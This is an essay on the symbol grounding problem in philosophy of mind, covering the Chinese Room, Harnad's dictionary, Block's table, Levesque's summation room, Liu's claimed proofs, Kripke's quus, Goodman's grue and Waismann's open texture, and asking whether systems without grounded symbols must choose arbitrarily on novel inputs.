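# Symbol grounding and how ungrounded symbols handle novel inputs

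## Symbols, meaning and the grounding problem

The symbol grounding problem, in philosophy of mind and cognitive science, is the problem of how the symbols a system manipulates could mean something to the system itself, and not only to the people who interpret it. A symbol here is a token (a word, a written mark, a state of a machine) whose shape has no natural tie to what it stands for. The letters of "dog" do not resemble a dog, and French speakers use *chien* for the same animal. A reader who knows the language connects the word to the animal. Grounding is whatever would make that connection without an outside reader's help.

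The grounding problem arose from a dispute over whether a mind is a kind of computer. By the 1970s, much of psychology and artificial intelligence assumed that thinking is manipulating symbols by rules, as computers do. Critics answered that a computer's symbols mean nothing to the computer. Some also predicted that such a system would do well on the cases its programmers had foreseen but fail on any others.

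### Symbol systems

Almost anything can pass for a symbol if one is generous enough, so the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, pieced together a strict definition from the theory of computation. A symbol system meets eight conditions:

1. It has physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer.
2. Explicit rules govern what happens to the tokens.
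3. The rules themselves consist of tokens.
4. The rules operate on the shapes of the tokens and never on their meanings.
5. What the rules do is combine and recombine tokens.
6. Some tokens are atomic.
7. Others are strings built from the atomic ones.
8. The whole system, rules included, bears a systematic interpretation: someone can read its tokens as standing for objects or describing states of affairs.

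School algebra, with its rules written out, is a fair example of a symbol system. A pupil can cancel a term added to both sides of an equation without knowing what *x* stands for. A thermostat is not a symbol system. One can describe it as following the rule "furnace on below 70 degrees", but it doesn't contain that rule in a form whose parts could be used in other rules. In Harnad's view, neural networks are not symbol systems either, because their patterns of connections don't break down into parts that recombine according to a formal grammar. Language models are neural networks, so an argument about symbol systems does not automatically apply to them.

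The philosopher John Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic Engines*, compared such systems to games. In peg solitaire, the weather and the colour of the pegs make no difference, and a peg is definitely either in a hole or not. He then described a game with two baskets and thirty-three lettered and numbered dominoes. It looks nothing like peg solitaire, but it is the same game because only the pattern of permitted moves counts, and the two games match position for position and move for move.

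Algebra is about numbers, whereas chess and peg solitaire are about nothing, but the rules of all three can be applied without regard to meaning. Haugeland's explanation is that algebra's tokens can be treated both as meaningless counters and as statements with an interpretation. If the opening statements are true under the interpretation, and no rule ever leads from truths to a falsehood, then a machine that only manipulates the counters will write down only truths. His slogan for this was "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself", where syntax covers the shapes and the rules for them, and semantics covers meaning and truth.

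That discovery made it reasonable to expect a lot from symbol systems, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of artificial intelligence, drew the largest conclusion. Their paper *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975) proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, which states that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. "Sufficient" meant that any such system, if large enough, could be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" meant that anything that shows general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. By general intelligent action they meant behaviour of human scope, in which the system acts in ways that suit its ends and adapts to the demands of the environment in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. They presented the hypothesis as an empirical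 claim that could be false.

Newell and Simon's symbols, however, differ somewhat from Harnad's. In their sense, an expression *designates* an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Their definition therefore includes a link to the object, whereas Harnad's conditions require only that somebody could interpret the tokens. Much of the critics' dispute is over whether this practical link amounts to meaning.

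### The Chinese Room

The best-known attack came from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he accepted weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind, but objected to strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. His main example was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate the hamburger, but a program with general information about restaurants could print the right answer when asked.

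Searle proposed to test the theory by doing what the computer does. He knows no Chinese, and he imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with English rules for correlating it with the first. He can apply these rules because they identify the characters by shape alone. A third batch comes with more English rules, for handing back certain shapes in response to others. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", the shapes he hands back "answers", and the English rules "the program".

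In time, the man in Searle's Chinese room follows the rules so quickly, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well. He understands those stories but not a word of the Chinese ones, even though he has the same program as the computer. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because the symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics".

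According to the *systems reply*, the man does not understand Chinese, but the whole system does, made up of the man, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stocks of characters. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it, do the calculations in his head and even work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese.

This answer is less decisive than it looks, because it assumes that any part of the man must lack what the man lacks. That does not always hold. For example, people cannot digest plant fibre, but bacteria in their guts can. Inferring from the parts to the whole is no safer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosopher David Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious. If those neurons thought only in Chinese, they could still collectively produce a person who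 understood English and no Chinese.

Searle also considers the suggestion that the man who has memorised the rules contains two subsystems, one for each language. He says the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle comes after which. His argument now depends on a missing connection between a word and a kind of food, rather than on parts and wholes.

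The *robot reply* tries to supply that connection. According to this reply, a computer would understand if it were placed inside a robot with a television camera and working arms and legs, and its program controlled the robot as it moved about, hammered nails and ate. Searle first remarks that accepting the reply means giving up the original claim, since understanding would then take causal relations with the world as well as symbol manipulation. He then imagines himself inside the robot, doing the computer's job. Some of the Chinese characters that reach him now come from the camera, and some that he hands back drive the motors. Because he does not know this, the camera's output is just more Chinese to him, and he understands no more than before.

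The strength of that answer depends on how the robot works. In Searle's version, the camera's signal is converted into arbitrary characters before it reaches him, so he simulates a robot in which nothing of the original image remains to guide the processing. A robot built differently would need a separate argument. Searle thought that some machines can understand, since he considered brains to be machines, and he left open whether something made of other materials could have the same causal powers. He denied that a program could be enough by itself.

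### The dictionary

Harnad restated the problem without Searle's views about the brain. He asked how the interpretation of a symbol system can be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

His illustration is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from this book alone might look up the characters for "zebra" and find the characters for "horse" and "stripes". Looking those up would lead only to more characters, and the learner would never find out what any of them meant. This version of the task is difficult but not impossible, since people who decipher dead languages manage something close to it. But they already have a language of their own and a lifetime's experience of the world, and they can use word frequencies and guesses about what an ancient people would have wanted to write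 down.

In the harder version, you have to learn a *first* language from the dictionary. Harnad thinks this is impossible, and that it is the right comparison for a purely symbolic model of the mind. In a footnote, he says the task would be just as hopeless if you also had all of Chinese literature and anything else that people can write down in symbols. He gives no proof of this, relying instead on the reader's sense that moving from one unknown symbol to another will never lead to a meaning, however many symbols there are.

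Defenders of symbolic models usually responded that symbols get their meaning once the system connects to the world "in the right way", an answer Harnad credits to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Harnad complains that this leaves nearly everything unexplained. He thinks picking out the objects and events that symbols refer to is almost the entire problem of cognition, so adding a camera to a finished symbol system would not solve it. He proposes tying elementary symbols to learned sensory categories.

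### Intrinsic and derived meaning

The figures on a pocket calculator have parasitic meaning, because they are about something only when someone interprets them. If a user keys in 7 × 8, the 56 on the display may be the price in euros of eight tickets at seven euros each, or the number of days in eight weeks. The user knows which, but the calculator does the same sum in both cases. The display's meaning is therefore *derived*. The user's thought that the tickets cost too much is about money whether or not anyone else interprets it, so its meaning is *intrinsic*. Haugeland makes the same distinction with the terms "original" and "derivative", and puts books and smoke signals on the derivative side. Searle says that people talk of an adding machine that "knows how" to add because tools are extensions of human purposes, but that the machine understands "exactly nothing".

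A user still cannot read the marks in just any way. Haugeland imagines a machine that prints strings such as "=5=1÷". With fifteen different marks, there are over a trillion ways to reassign the usual numbers and operations among them. Under one assignment, this string reads "9 ÷ 9 = 8" and the machine's other output is just as false. Under another, it reads "1 + 1 = 2" and everything else the machine prints is also true. Assignments that make all the output true are very rare, and Haugeland argues that such a reading reflects a real relation between the marks and the numbers. The workings of a system can therefore narrow down what its symbols could stand for, but this does not make the symbols mean anything to the machine. The calculator's symbols could also still stand equally well for euros or days.

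People often confuse three questions: what a symbol refers to, whether it means anything to the system that uses it, and whether the system feels anything. Searle's robot helps to separate them. Suppose the man inside the robot receives a certain character whenever the camera faces a hamburger, and only then. There is a good case that this character refers to hamburgers, and it would meet Newell and Simon's definition of designation if the robot's behaviour also depended on the hamburger. But to the man it is still a squiggle. So establishing what a symbol refers to does not settle whether it means anything to the system, or at least Searle's opponents need to argue that it does.

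Searle later restated his conclusion as one about consciousness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his 1980 argument does not directly support the change. One could hold that a program produces understanding without consciousness, or that a robot is as conscious as a dog but understands no language. Harnad also separates meaning from consciousness. He would count a system's meanings as intrinsic if it met his eight conditions and could also discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to, but he adds that this is "no guarantee" of subjective meaning. One can therefore ask what a symbol refers to, and whether it means anything to the system, without first deciding whether the system feels. Perhaps nothing means anything to a creature that feels nothing, but that claim needs its own argument.

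### Why new inputs matter

The Chinese Room cannot show that a lack of meaning affects what a system does, because Searle stipulates that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Haugeland distinguished two strategies for attacking the idea that minds are symbol systems. The "hollow shell" strategy is to argue that a machine could lack understanding however well it behaved, and the "poor substitute" strategy, which he thought more promising, is to argue that it will never behave that well. He compared them to objecting that wine made from coal tar would not be wine however it tasted, and that nobody could get it to taste right. The Chinese Room is a hollow-shell argument. The claim that systems without meaning go wrong on new inputs is a poor-substitute argument, so it needs a different kind of evidence.

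That evidence has to come from inputs outside the cases that the rules were written for or, in a system that learns, outside what its training covered. On familiar inputs, if the rules are good, a system to which nothing means anything gives the same answers as one that understands. The same is true of some unfamiliar inputs. For example, a calculator correctly multiplies pairs of numbers that nobody has ever entered, because the rules of arithmetic already cover them. Newell and Simon similarly observed that as long as a task is narrow, designers can foresee everything the environment will do, and the demands of intelligence are not apparent.

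Harnad believed that programmers had already seen ungrounded symbols fail on novel inputs. A program that interprets scenes can describe who did what and why, yet fail to infer that a telephone is still there after someone hangs up and leaves the room. He blamed the lack of grounding, because the programmer must guess at endless contingencies in advance, and each added rule only relates symbols to other symbols. But he reported this as a common frustration among programmers and offered no test of his explanation. The program may have failed simply because nobody had written a rule about telephones. Harnad qualified his position elsewhere in the paper, writing that if symbol systems alone could produce all the intelligent performance that engineers want, there would be no reason to demand that their symbols have intrinsic meaning.

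## The argument that ungrounded symbols force arbitrary choices

Harnad's qualification makes behaviour decisive, so a critic has to say where ungrounded systems go wrong and why.

### Reason as a universal instrument

The claim that machines must fail at some tasks predates computers. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes proposed two ways to tell a machine from a person. First, a machine might utter words, but it could never arrange them to answer whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest person can. Second, a machine that did many things better than people would still fail at others, revealing that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. He called reason a "universal instrument" that serves on every occasion, whereas a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each action. He thought it practically impossible for a machine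 to contain enough arrangements for everything that happens in a life.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), suspected that some version of this argument was valid, but thought its plausibility depended on assuming that a machine can be in relatively few states. A digital computer can be in so many states that it could, in principle, respond to what would look like an indefinite number of situations. Dreyfus offered a different objection, that being in a situation at all may require practical activity, and therefore a body that moves and handles things. If so, a computer might fail in new sorts of situations however many states it had.

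One of Dreyfus's examples is a hazy layer on an apple, which looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. In another, a person reaches for water, gets a mouthful of milk, and for a moment tastes neither. The person soon guesses milk rather than gasoline, because they are having a meal. Dreyfus allowed that a computer could test a series of hypotheses to see which best fitted the data, but he considered this far less flexible than what people do.

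He also thought further progress towards a machine that takes dictation was unlikely, because people hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds depending on the meaning they expect. Phones now take dictation routinely. He was right that context matters in hearing speech, but engineers found ways to use context without giving the machine a body.

### The premises

None of these authors sets out the whole argument about new inputs. It has to be reconstructed from several of them, and the wording here belongs to none:

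1. A symbol system responds only to the shapes of its symbols.
2. Its rules fit the world because people who knew what the symbols meant wrote them, or because someone fitted them to past cases.
3. For an input outside that range, the rules give no answer, or one that fits what the symbols stand for only by accident.
4. A choice is principled only if the system makes it because of what the symbols stand for.

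So a system whose symbols are ungrounded chooses arbitrarily on novel inputs. Its defenders usually add that if people do better, meaning explains why.

Searle and Harnad both accept the premise about shapes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle holds that computation is "defined purely formally or syntactically", while minds have actual contents. Both also accept the part of premise 2 about authors. In *Connecting Object to Symbol in Modeling Cognition*, Harnad (1992) describes an uninterpreted symbol system as "hanging from a sky hook", because its only meaning is what people project onto it. The part of premise 2 about past cases extends the argument to systems that learn.

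The premise about new inputs comes from Descartes, and Harnad's complaint that programmers have to guess at every contingency is a version of it. Searle does not need the premise, since the man in his Chinese Room answers perfectly. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) makes a related claim. It describes as the "most defensible position" the view that statistical systems do well on tasks that pattern matching can solve and fail systematically on tasks that require reference to real-world states. Bakshi adds that it remains contested whether this gap is structural. This distinction differs from the one between familiar and new inputs, because pattern matching may still solve an unfamiliar task.

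Premise 4 has the weakest pedigree. Descartes comes nearest, with his contrast between acting from knowledge and acting from the arrangement of one's parts.

The added point about people is weaker than it looks. Descartes, Dreyfus and Harnad all expected machines to fail where people succeed, but for different reasons. Descartes said that machines lacked an immaterial soul, Dreyfus said they lacked a body engaged in practical activity, and Harnad said they lacked a connection between symbols and sensory categories. We could not tell from the failure alone which of them was right. It might also have a more ordinary cause, such as too few rules or too little experience.

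The argument also has a logical problem. If a system responds only to the shapes of symbols, and a choice is principled only when what the symbols stand for is the reason for it, then a symbol system never makes a principled choice, on new inputs or old. Premises 2 and 3 would then be unnecessary. They are needed only if meaning can be a reason indirectly. For example, a calculator's answer is "because of" what the numerals stand for if an engineer who knew their meaning designed it to give that answer. Choices on familiar inputs can then be principled because of the engineer's knowledge, and the argument becomes a claim about where that knowledge ends.

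### Four grades of novelty

How far that knowledge extends depends on what is new about the input. For example, a warehouse program might read the labels on parcels and print where to put them. Its rules send parcels marked FRAGILE to a top shelf and those marked FROZEN to the cold store.

- **A new instance of a known kind.** A parcel of frozen peas arrives from a supplier that has never used the warehouse before. The rule covers it.
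- **A new combination of known symbols.** A parcel arrives marked both FRAGILE and FROZEN. If the cold store has a top shelf, the two rules combine and give the right answer in a case their author may never have considered. If it has no shelves, they conflict, and the result may depend on which rule happens to come first in the program.
- **A kind with no symbol.** Someone sends a box of live bees. The program has no rule for bees, so it stops or falls back on some default.
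- **A changed situation.** The power to the cold store fails overnight. The label still says FROZEN and the program still prints "cold store", but that symbol now stands for a warm room.

The premise about new inputs is false for the peas. It may be true for the fragile frozen parcel, depending on how the rules combine. In Harnad's example of successful combination, a robot that can already recognise horses and stripes receives the string "zebra = horse & stripes" and could then, in principle, identify a zebra at first sight. His robot's symbols are grounded, but a system can also combine symbols by their shapes alone if somebody has supplied the right rule.

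The bees and the power cut suit the argument much better, but for different reasons. The program has no rule for the bees, though its author could at least make it print an error message. After the power cut, every rule still applies, so the program keeps sending ice cream to a room that is now warm.

### Three senses of "arbitrary"

Calling a choice arbitrary can mean that it is *random*, as if the program picked a shelf by lottery. In that sense, the conclusion is false of most programs, because an ordinary program gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input in the same state, whether or not the answer makes sense.

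A choice can also be determinate but fixed by irrelevant features. An example is ELIZA, a program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes how the program looked for keywords and ranked them. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so "My father is afraid of everybody" drew a question about the user's father. If a remark contained no keyword, the program might return to an earlier one, such as that the user's boyfriend had made them come there, and ask whether the two were connected. If it had nothing to return to, it used a stock line such as "Who is the psychiatrist here, you or me?" These lines could follow any remark that contained none of the listed words.

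Finally, a choice can be *borrowed*, meaning that it is fitting, but only for reasons that the designer has. A calculator that prints 56 for 7 × 8 is right because its engineers relied on arithmetic when they designed it, not because it has reasons of its own.

The argument is easiest to defend if "arbitrary" means borrowed, but then it is not specific to novel inputs, since the calculator's answer to its most familiar sum is borrowed too. As with the Chinese Room, this version also does not predict any mistakes. If "arbitrary" means irrelevant, the argument leads to a testable prediction that features unrelated to the purpose will determine the response to new inputs. This second version is the one worth defending, but it needs much more support, and showing that a system's reasons are borrowed does not provide it.

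### Block's table

Block imagined a machine that fits the premise about new inputs almost perfectly. He meant it to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

Only finitely many strings of sentences are short enough to type in an hour. Suppose a very large team lists every one that reads as a conversation in which at least one party is sensible, perhaps by writing the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C, and the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. Because every string on the list is sensible, the machine can go on like this for an hour without a foolish reply, whichever strings it picks.

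Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun and put it there. He concedes that nobody could build the machine in any ordinary way. He starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation takes a hundred sentences, that gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. But a definition has to hold in every logically possible case, so a machine that is only logically possible is enough to refute it.

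The table is a pure case of premise 3. It has no entries for the sixty-first minute and no rule that goes beyond the listed strings, so the machine cannot reply once the conversation leaves the list.

Even within the hour, the list can include every string of words without anticipating every situation in which someone might type it. Suppose the interrogator asks about the latest events in the Middle East. That sentence is on the list, but the team wrote the reply before the events took place. Block suggests that the programmers could simulate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years, or else reprogram the machine periodically. The first option avoids the question, and the second makes the machine depend again on people who know what the words mean.

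Block does not think the same is true of every machine that people design. If programmers found general principles of learning and problem solving and built them in, he thinks the resulting intelligence would be the machine's own, just as a child's intelligence is its own however hard the parents worked on it. He objects to the machine in his thought experiment because it substitutes memory for intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, rejects his focus on inner processes and finds the fault in the machine's linguistic behaviour. Neither Block nor the reply objects to the machine merely because it works on the shapes of symbols.

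### Levesque's summation room

The computer scientist Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), compared a table of this kind with a rule that does the same job. In his summation room, a person who cannot add receives a sheet of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return the total by following a book.

Book A is a table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The reader uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on until the last number leads to the answer. Each of the twenty numbers has 10¹⁰ possible values, so the book needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, though the usual estimate is nearer 10⁸⁰, which makes the book even less feasible. A partial table would not help either, because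 even with 10²⁰ entries, about the most he thought anyone could store, it would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

Book B is a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table that gives a two-digit number for each pair of digits, along with instructions for using it. To combine the digit 7 with the number 058, for example, the reader does the following:

1. Look up 7 and 8, which gives 15. Keep the 5 as the last digit of the result.
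2. Look up the 1 from that answer and the middle digit, 5, which gives 06. Keep the 6 as the middle digit.
3. Look up the 0 from that answer and the first digit, 0, which gives 00. The result is 065.

The reader repeats this for all twenty digits in the rightmost column, writes down the last digit of the result, carries the rest to the next column, and continues left. By my count, this takes three look-ups for each of twenty digits in each of ten columns, or six hundred in all, in a table with only a hundred entries.

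Book B gives its reader a general competence that Book A does not, even if the reader does not know that the marks are numbers. Levesque notes that the procedure would still work if unfamiliar symbols replaced the usual digits. He maintains that someone who memorises Book B can add, even without realising it, because the procedure extends easily to lists of any length.

Levesque was arguing against Searle. He argues that even in this simple room the behaviour is too complex for anything without the appropriate mental qualities to produce, and that convincing Chinese must be even harder to fake. The step from addition to Chinese is debatable, because addition has a short exact procedure and nobody knows whether conversation has one. Levesque admits that one can only speak vaguely about the book in Searle's room.

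The argument about new inputs does not depend on who is right about Searle. Nobody has foreseen more than a tiny fraction of the 10²⁰⁰ lists. On all the others, a person to whom the marks mean nothing still gives the one correct answer, because whoever wrote the pamphlet knew how addition works and wrote a rule that covers far more cases than anyone could list. The rule can therefore determine the answer to an input that nobody anticipated, so premise 3 is false as it stands.

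The rule in the pamphlet determines the sum of every list, but not whether the numbers should be added. If half of the twenty numbers are prices in dollars and the rest are prices in yen, the reader of Book B will add them correctly and get a useless total.

### What survives

In both the mixed-currency and failed cold store examples, the right response depends on a fact about what the symbols stand for, but that fact does not affect the symbols the system receives. When the system receives symbols *x*, its rules give a response *f*(*x*). If two situations both produce *x* but call for different responses, *f*(*x*) is wrong in at least one of them, whatever rule *f* is.

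This gives the argument a form that survives the summation room:

1. A symbol system's response depends only on the shapes it receives and on its rules.
2. Those rules may determine the right answer for endlessly many inputs that nobody foresaw.
3. In some new situations, though, the fitting response depends on a fact about what the symbols stand for that neither the input nor the rules reflect.
4. The system would then respond in the same way if the fact were otherwise, so if its response fits, it fits by accident.

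In those situations, the choice is arbitrary in the sense of being irrelevant. This conclusion is weaker than the original, and it also applies to grounded systems. A warehouse worker who gets the labels by telephone from another city will also send the ice cream to the warm room. A worker on the spot would feel the warm air, but a program with a thermometer and a rule about temperature would do equally well.

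The bee case is different because the system may well receive the relevant information, since the label includes the words LIVE BEES. The program lacks a way to get from its old rules to a sensible treatment of a new kind of thing. Past cases alone don't single out one way of doing this (the problem of underdetermination), but that doesn't show that only a grounded system could have one. Anyone who claims this has to show that grounding contributes something that more input and better general rules could not.

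### Liu's proof

In *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding*, Zhangchi Liu (2025) claims to have proved by logic that no general rule inside a symbol system can make all the new connections between symbols and meanings that the system will need.

The paper defines a symbolic language as a triple ⟨S, D, G⟩. S is a set of symbols. D gives, for each symbol, the set of symbols that directly define it. G is the subset of symbols that have their grounding from outside and need no definition. Start from a symbol *s*, collect the symbols that define it, then those that define them, and so on. The result is the definitional closure C(*s*). A symbol is *groundable* if its closure contains at least one member of G:

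C(*s*) ∩ G ≠ ∅

Requiring at least one word in a definition to be in G is a very weak condition. If "florp" is defined as "a horse that glims", where "horse" is in G and nobody has ever explained "glims", then "florp" counts as groundable, though a reader would have little idea what it meant.

If G is empty, nothing is groundable, which follows at once from the definition. The more ambitious theorem concerns systems in which G is finite but not empty. Liu assumes that the system can do ordinary arithmetic and assigns a code number to every sentence, a technique due to the logician Kurt Gödel, so that statements about numbers can serve as statements about sentences. A standard result called the diagonal lemma then yields a sentence P for which the system proves:

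P ↔ P is not groundable by G

Liu argues that if P is groundable, then what P asserts is false and the system proves not-P, which contradicts the system's consistency. So P must be ungroundable, in which case it is true and the system proves it. The supposed result is a provable sentence whose meaning goes beyond everything in G.

The reasoning about the groundable case is mistaken. Proving not-P makes the system inconsistent only if the system also proves P, and a groundable P need not be provable. Groundability depends on which symbols occur in a chain of definitions, while provability depends on what follows from the axioms. "Horses have six legs" is false, though every word in it could be grounded. P might therefore be groundable, false and refutable without contradiction. Liu's argument resembles Gödel's, but the conflict in Gödel's arises because his sentence is about its own provability.

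The theorem about new connections builds on this one. Liu calls such a connection a *grounding act* and distinguishes two forms. In one, the system links a symbol to something already in G. Suppose a general rule requires the system to ground any ungrounded sentence it has proved. When the system applies this rule to P, P gains a link to G and becomes groundable. P is now false, so according to Liu the system has contradicted its own theorem. This argument relies on the faulty result about P, and it also confuses a change with a contradiction. A rule to open the door whenever it is shut makes "the door is shut" false every time it is applied, but that doesn't make the rule inconsistent. Grounding P likewise changes the definitions, so the old sentence describes the system before the change, and a new one is needed to describe it afterwards.

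The other form of grounding act adds a new symbol to G to represent a new external experience. Liu argues that no internal rule can deduce this step, because inference works only on symbols the system already has. This is plausible for a completely closed system, but it is nearly true by definition, since the proof never gives the system any input. A program with a camera could add new symbols by following a fixed rule, such as "if an image matches no stored category, take the next unused name and attach it to the image". The formalism does not address whether the new name would mean anything to the program.

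Liu grants that restricted rules for some symbols may be possible, but argues that no fixed outside algorithm could manage the updates either, because the algorithm and the system would together form a larger system whose initial axioms and rules completely determine its behaviour. That would be true only if nothing entered from the world in the meantime.

A companion paper, *An Algorithmic Information-Theoretic Perspective on the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Liu, 2025), allows for input. It defines a "world" as a string of binary digits, and a system S grounds a world *g* if it can compress it. This means that K(*g*|S), the length of the shortest program that produces *g* given S, must be much smaller than the length of *g*. Fewer than one in a thousand strings can be shortened by more than ten digits, so a system with no information about any particular world grounds almost none of them.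 But that limit applies equally to people, and a world without regularities would give nobody, grounded or not, a basis for handling a new case.

The companion paper also invokes the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's theorem that a consistent formal system cannot prove, for any particular string, that its complexity exceeds a certain bound. Liu takes this to mean that a fixed learning algorithm cannot detect regularities beyond some limit. But the theorem limits proofs that a string has no short description. It does not prevent a program from finding a short description that exists and running it to check that it produces the string.

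The most useful step in the companion paper is its argument that a computation's output cannot contain more information than the program and its input together. Liu concludes from this that a system can adapt to an unfamiliar world only with information from outside, "for instance through observation or learning". A symbol system with no outside input therefore probably couldn't work out what a new symbol stands for, but the argument gives no reason to doubt that a fixed program could do so with a camera, a thermometer or a steady supply of new text, because the missing information could arrive as input.

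## Why past use does not settle a new case

The strongest objection to the argument that ungrounded symbols force arbitrary choices is that past cases may leave the next one open for people as well. If so, facing an open choice can't be what sets apart a system whose symbols mean nothing to it. A warehouse worker who has watched bees and eaten honey knows what the label "live bees" means, but none of the worker's earlier parcels was alive, so they don't settle where to put this one. Philosophers arrived at this objection through examples about words that people understand well, and computer scientists arrived at it separately through counting arguments.

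### Quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), used the example of addition. Suppose that every number you have ever added was below 57. Someone now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that, given how you have always used the word "plus", you should have answered 5. She suggests that by "plus" you meant a different function, quus:

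*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as plus. Kripke calls the sceptic's suggestion that you meant quus "absolutely wild", and nobody is supposed to believe it. But if the sceptic is wrong, some fact about you ought to make it true that you meant plus, and that fact is surprisingly hard to find.

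If you say that you learned a general rule for addition rather than a list of sums, Kripke's sceptic can question what the words in the rule mean. Suppose the rule is to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the lot. She can suggest that by "count" you may have meant *quount*. To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless it was made by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), she can treat any further rule you cite in the same way.

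Seeing and touching all 125 marbles does not help. The sceptic agrees that they are there, but disputes which operation your earlier use of "count" committed you to. The same puzzle arises for words that people learn by looking. In *Meaning and Rule-Following*, a speaker has applied the word "bos" to all the cows she has met and to nothing else, and then meets her first purple cow. She can see that it is a cow and that it is purple, but her past use does not settle whether "bos" covers purple cows.

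Anyone who follows Levesque's pamphlet gets a definite total for a list that nobody has added before. This does not answer the sceptic, because a definite output is not necessarily a correct one. A damaged calculator that prints 5 for 68 + 57 also gives a definite output. We call it broken because its makers meant it to add, and the sceptic's doubt is about what people mean.

Kripke requires an answer to the sceptic to show why you are justified in saying 125. Otherwise, he writes, the sceptic "has not been answered when he holds that my present response is arbitrary". Critics of ungrounded symbols make the same charge of arbitrariness against machines, but here it applies to a competent adult doing a sum. Kripke was presenting a problem he found in Wittgenstein, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that he endorsed neither the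 sceptic's argument nor the solution he described.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), raised a similar problem about prediction. A thing is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before some future date *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colors for an emerald first dug up after *t*.

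Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words you start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not grounds for dismissing it. A thing is *bleen* if it is blue and examined before *t*, or green and not examined before *t*. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green": a green thing is one that is grue and examined before *t*, or bleen and not examined before *t*.

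Looking at the new emerald would settle its colour but leave nothing to predict, and the old emeralds look the same on both hypotheses. The senses do create a preference for green, though, because human eyes respond to light and not to the date. A green thing seen before *t* looks like a green thing seen after it, while two grue things may look quite different, so someone who learns through such eyes will expect the next emerald to be green. This preference comes from the body, but it doesn't prove that the next emerald is green, and a simple colour sensor would give a program the same preference.

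Goodman's own solution relied on habit. People have often used "green" to make predictions and have never used "grue" that way, so "green" is better *entrenched*. Entrenchment is a fact about how words have been used, so a system with a good enough record of what people have written could take it into account without ever having seen anything green.

### Open texture

Nobody takes quus and grue seriously as rivals, but Friedrich Waismann was interested in cases where competent speakers really would not know what to say. He introduced the idea of *open texture* in 1945, and *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) sets it out. A word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the world determine whether the word applies.

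Waismann imagines checking the statement that there is a cat next door. You go in, see the cat, pat it and get it to purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Even such close contact doesn't settle whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. You could know everything about this animal and still hesitate, because nobody who used the word "cat" had ever had to decide about an animal like this.

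Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. Vague words such as "heap" and "pink" are ones people already waver over in everyday use, and a more precise rule can stop the wavering. For example, Shapiro and Roberts suggest agreeing to call a man "tall" if and only if he is at least 1.835 metres tall. Nobody can write such a rule in advance for open texture, because nobody knows where a gap in the word's meaning will appear. "Mother" was a fairly definite word until medicine made it possible for one woman to produce the egg and another to carry the child.

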